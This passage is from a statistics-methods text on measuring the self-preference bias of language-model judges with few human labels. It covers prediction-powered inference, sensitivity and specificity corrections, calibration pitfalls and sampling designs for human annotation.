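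Estimating the weight also adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted method can do worse than human labels alone. Its inventors' claim that it always improves on them holds only for large samples. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.16 for 40 labels and 0.35 for 10. Using the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the win rate also introduces a small bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the labels in two and using each half to choose the weight for the other, but it raises the threshold for 40 labels to 0.24. In the invented study, the correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.66, so the researcher could not be sure of passing either threshold. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) likewise found that prediction-powered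 inference sometimes did worse than ordinary methods when human labels were very scarce.

### The judge's verdicts as machine labels

A study of self-preference already has one large set of machine labels, the judge's own verdicts. If the judge replaces the outside model in the basic formula, its mean over all *N* pairs appears in both win rates and cancels out. This leaves the average difference between judge and people on the *n* annotated pairs, which is the ordinary paired comparison. Running the judge on thousands of extra pairs therefore adds nothing unless the researcher also changes the weight or brings in an outside model.

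The table assumes 40 human labels, a very large number of machine labels, win rates near 50% and a judge that disagrees with people on 30% of pairs.

| How the researcher estimates the surplus | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Judge minus people, on the 40 annotated pairs | 8.7 |
| Judge on all pairs, minus people on 40 | 7.9 |
| The same, using the judge's labels with the best weight | 7.2 |
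| The same, using an outside model with *r* = 0.5 | 6.8 |
| The same, using an outside model with *r* = 0.8 | 4.7 |

The paired comparison ranks last because the judge and the people disagree so often. It would beat the second method if they disagreed less than 25% of the time. An outside model whose verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.8 would lower the smallest surplus the study could reliably detect from 24 points to 13. A correlation of 0.5 would lower it only to 19.

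### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Here, the outside model's sensitivity *S* is how often it picks the judge's answer when people prefer that answer. Its specificity *C* is how often it picks the rival's answer when people prefer the rival's. The researcher estimates both from a calibration set, which is a set of pairs with both human and model labels. If the model's win rate for the judge's answers is *k*, the corrected win rate is

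*p* = (*k* + *C* − 1)/(*S* + *C* − 1).

This is the formula that Gao and colleagues used for leaderboards, in different notation. Lee and colleagues add an interval that allows for errors in all three inputs. The squared standard error is

[*k*(1 − *k*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁]/(*S* + *C* − 1)²,

where people prefer the judge's answer in *m*₁ of the calibration pairs and the rival's in *m*₀. To suit small samples, they first add one success and one failure to the counts behind *S* and *C*, make a similar adjustment to *k*, and shift the centre of the interval slightly.

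In the invented study, the sensitivity is 18/22, or 82%, and the specificity is 11/18, or 61%. The corrected win rate is (0.58 + 0.61 − 1)/(0.82 + 0.61 − 1), or about 45%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 79%. The 40 human verdicts alone give a narrower interval, from 40% to 69%, because the correction divides by 0.43, which more than doubles any error in the numerator.

The correction can be more precise than human labels alone if the outside model is accurate enough. When the true win rate is 50% and the model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition for this, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples, unless the model is perfect. On the Claude Opus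 4 votes, the correction's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

The estimate by Lee and colleagues allows the calibration set to have a different win rate from the main data. Prediction-powered inference requires the annotated pairs to be a random sample of the pairs under study, or to be weighted to make up for the difference. In a simulation where the true win rate was 50% and the rate in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%, Lee and colleagues' estimate stayed correct on average, while the basic prediction-powered estimate did not. A researcher could therefore reuse old human labels, but only if the model makes each kind of error equally often in the old and new data.

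### Why one calibration does not fit every author

A self-preferring judge breaks that condition. Suppose a researcher wants to correct the judge's own verdicts and calibrates them on comparisons between other models, where its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. When one of the answers is its own, favouritism raises its sensitivity to 90% and lowers its specificity to 60%. If its answers deserve to win half the time, it picks them in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of pairs. The borrowed rates turn this into

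(0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 75%.

The true win rate is 50%, so the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth. Because the judge's 65% is below the corrected 75%, the judge appears to underrate itself by 10 points when it overrates itself by 15.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. The error from borrowed rates is

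[*p* × (true *S* − borrowed *S*) − (1 − *p*) × (true *C* − borrowed *C*)]/(borrowed *S* + borrowed *C* − 1),

which is (0.05 + 0.10)/0.60, or 25 points, in the example. Prediction-powered inference offers no way round this. Fiedler shows that if it borrows another model's calibration in the same way, it becomes the same formula.

He also tested the problem on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the true answers are known. Mistral Large marked the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral's raw marks put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Favouritism is an unlikely cause, because Gemma 4 31B was just as strict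 with Gemma 3, a model from its own family. Separate calibration with the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

Passing a check for equal error rates does not make pooling safe. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well Mistral distinguished right from wrong answers for the two models. The models' true accuracies were almost equal, yet the pooled correction estimated Gemma's accuracy to be 9 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero.

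Outside models can have uneven error rates too. When GPT-4o-mini labelled Claude Opus 4's comparisons, Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated its specificity at 74% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% against Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from about two dozen votes, so some of the spread is due to chance.

The solution is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for its own answers, its family's answers and other models' answers. Lee and colleagues propose the same approach for features such as length, correcting the win rate within each group and then averaging the groups. But 40 labels split three ways leave about 13 per group, and only six or seven for each sensitivity or specificity. If the judge is right on four of seven, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 25% to 84%. Prediction-powered inference works better with so few labels because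 it estimates only one average difference per group, but at a correlation of 0.5 its standard error still rises from 6.8 points with 40 labels to 12 with 13. A study that tests only whether a judge favours its own answers should use all its labels on pairs that contain them.

### How much machine labels can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when both kinds of label are yes-or-no and people annotate a random sample, no unbiased method can beat optimally weighted prediction-powered inference. The savings from any such method therefore cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), however many machine labels the researcher buys.

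They then show that *r*² cannot exceed one half if the labelling model's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, adding machine labels can at most double the effective number of human labels, so 40 human labels combined with machine labels are worth no more than 80 human labels alone.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The labelling model identifies all ten wrong answers, and its only mistakes are marking ten correct answers as wrong. Only half of the 20 answers it marks as wrong are actually wrong. The *r*² between its labels and the true labels is 0.44, so 40 human labels combined with machine labels are as informative as 72 human labels alone.

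In pairwise comparisons, the score is a win rate, so the condition often fails. For example, an outside model might agree with people 70% of the time while the answers it labels win only 55% of the time. But the ceiling of 1/(1 − *r*²) still applies, and with evenly split verdicts, machine labels can double the effective number of human labels only when agreement reaches about 85%. GPT-4 agreed with experts about that often on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and Dorner and colleagues found gains there close to, but below, a factor of two.

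Gains were larger when strong models marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using a model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels also helped. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the gain was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the labelling model makes only half as many mistakes as the model it marks, the theoretical limit on the gain rises to four.

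Later work mostly limits the gain researchers can expect in a small study. Mani and colleagues show that a small number of human labels may not produce even a modest gain. Lee and colleagues' AlpacaEval result is more encouraging, with a fairly cheap model improving precision on an easier task. The limit also assumes that every pair is equally likely to go to a human annotator, and researchers can change those probabilities.

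### Choosing which pairs people annotate

Simple random sampling is the safest choice because it needs no weights. Stratifying by authorship guarantees that the sample includes enough of the judge's own answers, but the groups then need reweighting. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) describes how to use fewer labels by sampling more from groups where the results vary more.

Pairs on which the judge and the outside model disagree are an obvious target for human annotation, since at least one of the two must be wrong. Suppose they agree on 70% of pairs. Where they agree, people reject 10% of the judge's verdicts and the judge's surplus is 2 points. Where they disagree, people reject 54% of its verdicts and the surplus is 30 points. The true surplus across all pairs is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4 points. The table shows the results when people annotate 40 pairs.

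| Pairs annotated | Standard error with weights (points) | Average estimate with weights (points) | Average estimate without weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | 7.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 28 agreements, 12 disagreements | 7.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 20 agreements, 20 disagreements | 6.7 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| 10 agreements, 30 disagreements | 7.9 | 10.4 | 23.0 |

Omitting the weights more than doubles the apparent bias in the last row, and more labels would not fix this. Even with the right weights, that design is less precise than random sampling, because ten pairs have to represent 70% of the data.

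Some methods give each pair its own probability of annotation, π. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model to find the pairs whose human labels would be most informative. The human win rate is then the average over all *N* pairs of

model label + (*a*/π) × (human label − model label),

where *a* is 1 if people annotated the pair and 0 if they did not. A pair with a 5% chance of annotation counts 20 times, since it stands in for about 19 similar pairs that nobody checked. The paper reports savings of more than 80% of the labels that ordinary methods need in some experiments, well beyond a factor of two. AI judges may offer less: when Dorner and colleagues tried stratified sampling on strong models, machine labels rarely more than doubled the value of the human ones.

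Every pair needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a kind of pair that people never label. This matters most for the harmful self-preference rate, which is measured only on pairs that the judge's answers lose. Suppose a judge's answers lose 120 of 1,000 pairs, and the outside model flags 72 of those losses along with 88 pairs that the judge's answers win. Annotating only the flagged pairs would find losses more efficiently, since 45% of them are losses, compared with 12% of all pairs. But it would leave out the 48 losses that the outside model got wrong, and the judge may well make the same mistakes. If the judge picks its own answer in 40% of the flagged losses and 80% of the others, its harmful rate is 56%, but the flagged pairs alone would give an estimate of 40%.

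Using the first few results to decide how many labels each group needs can also go wrong. *TS-Neyman* (2026) compared several allocation rules on a text-classification test, where the ideal allocation scored 1 and less efficient ones scored higher. Dividing the labels equally between groups scored 1.0 to 1.2. A rule that kept sending labels wherever the early results varied most scored 1.8 to 34, because a group that looked uniform at first received too few labels to reveal the mistake.

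*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary intervals generally lose their guarantee if the researcher looks at the data to decide when to stop annotating, and develops intervals that remain valid. With only 40 labels, it is simpler to fix the number of pairs and their selection probabilities before annotation starts.
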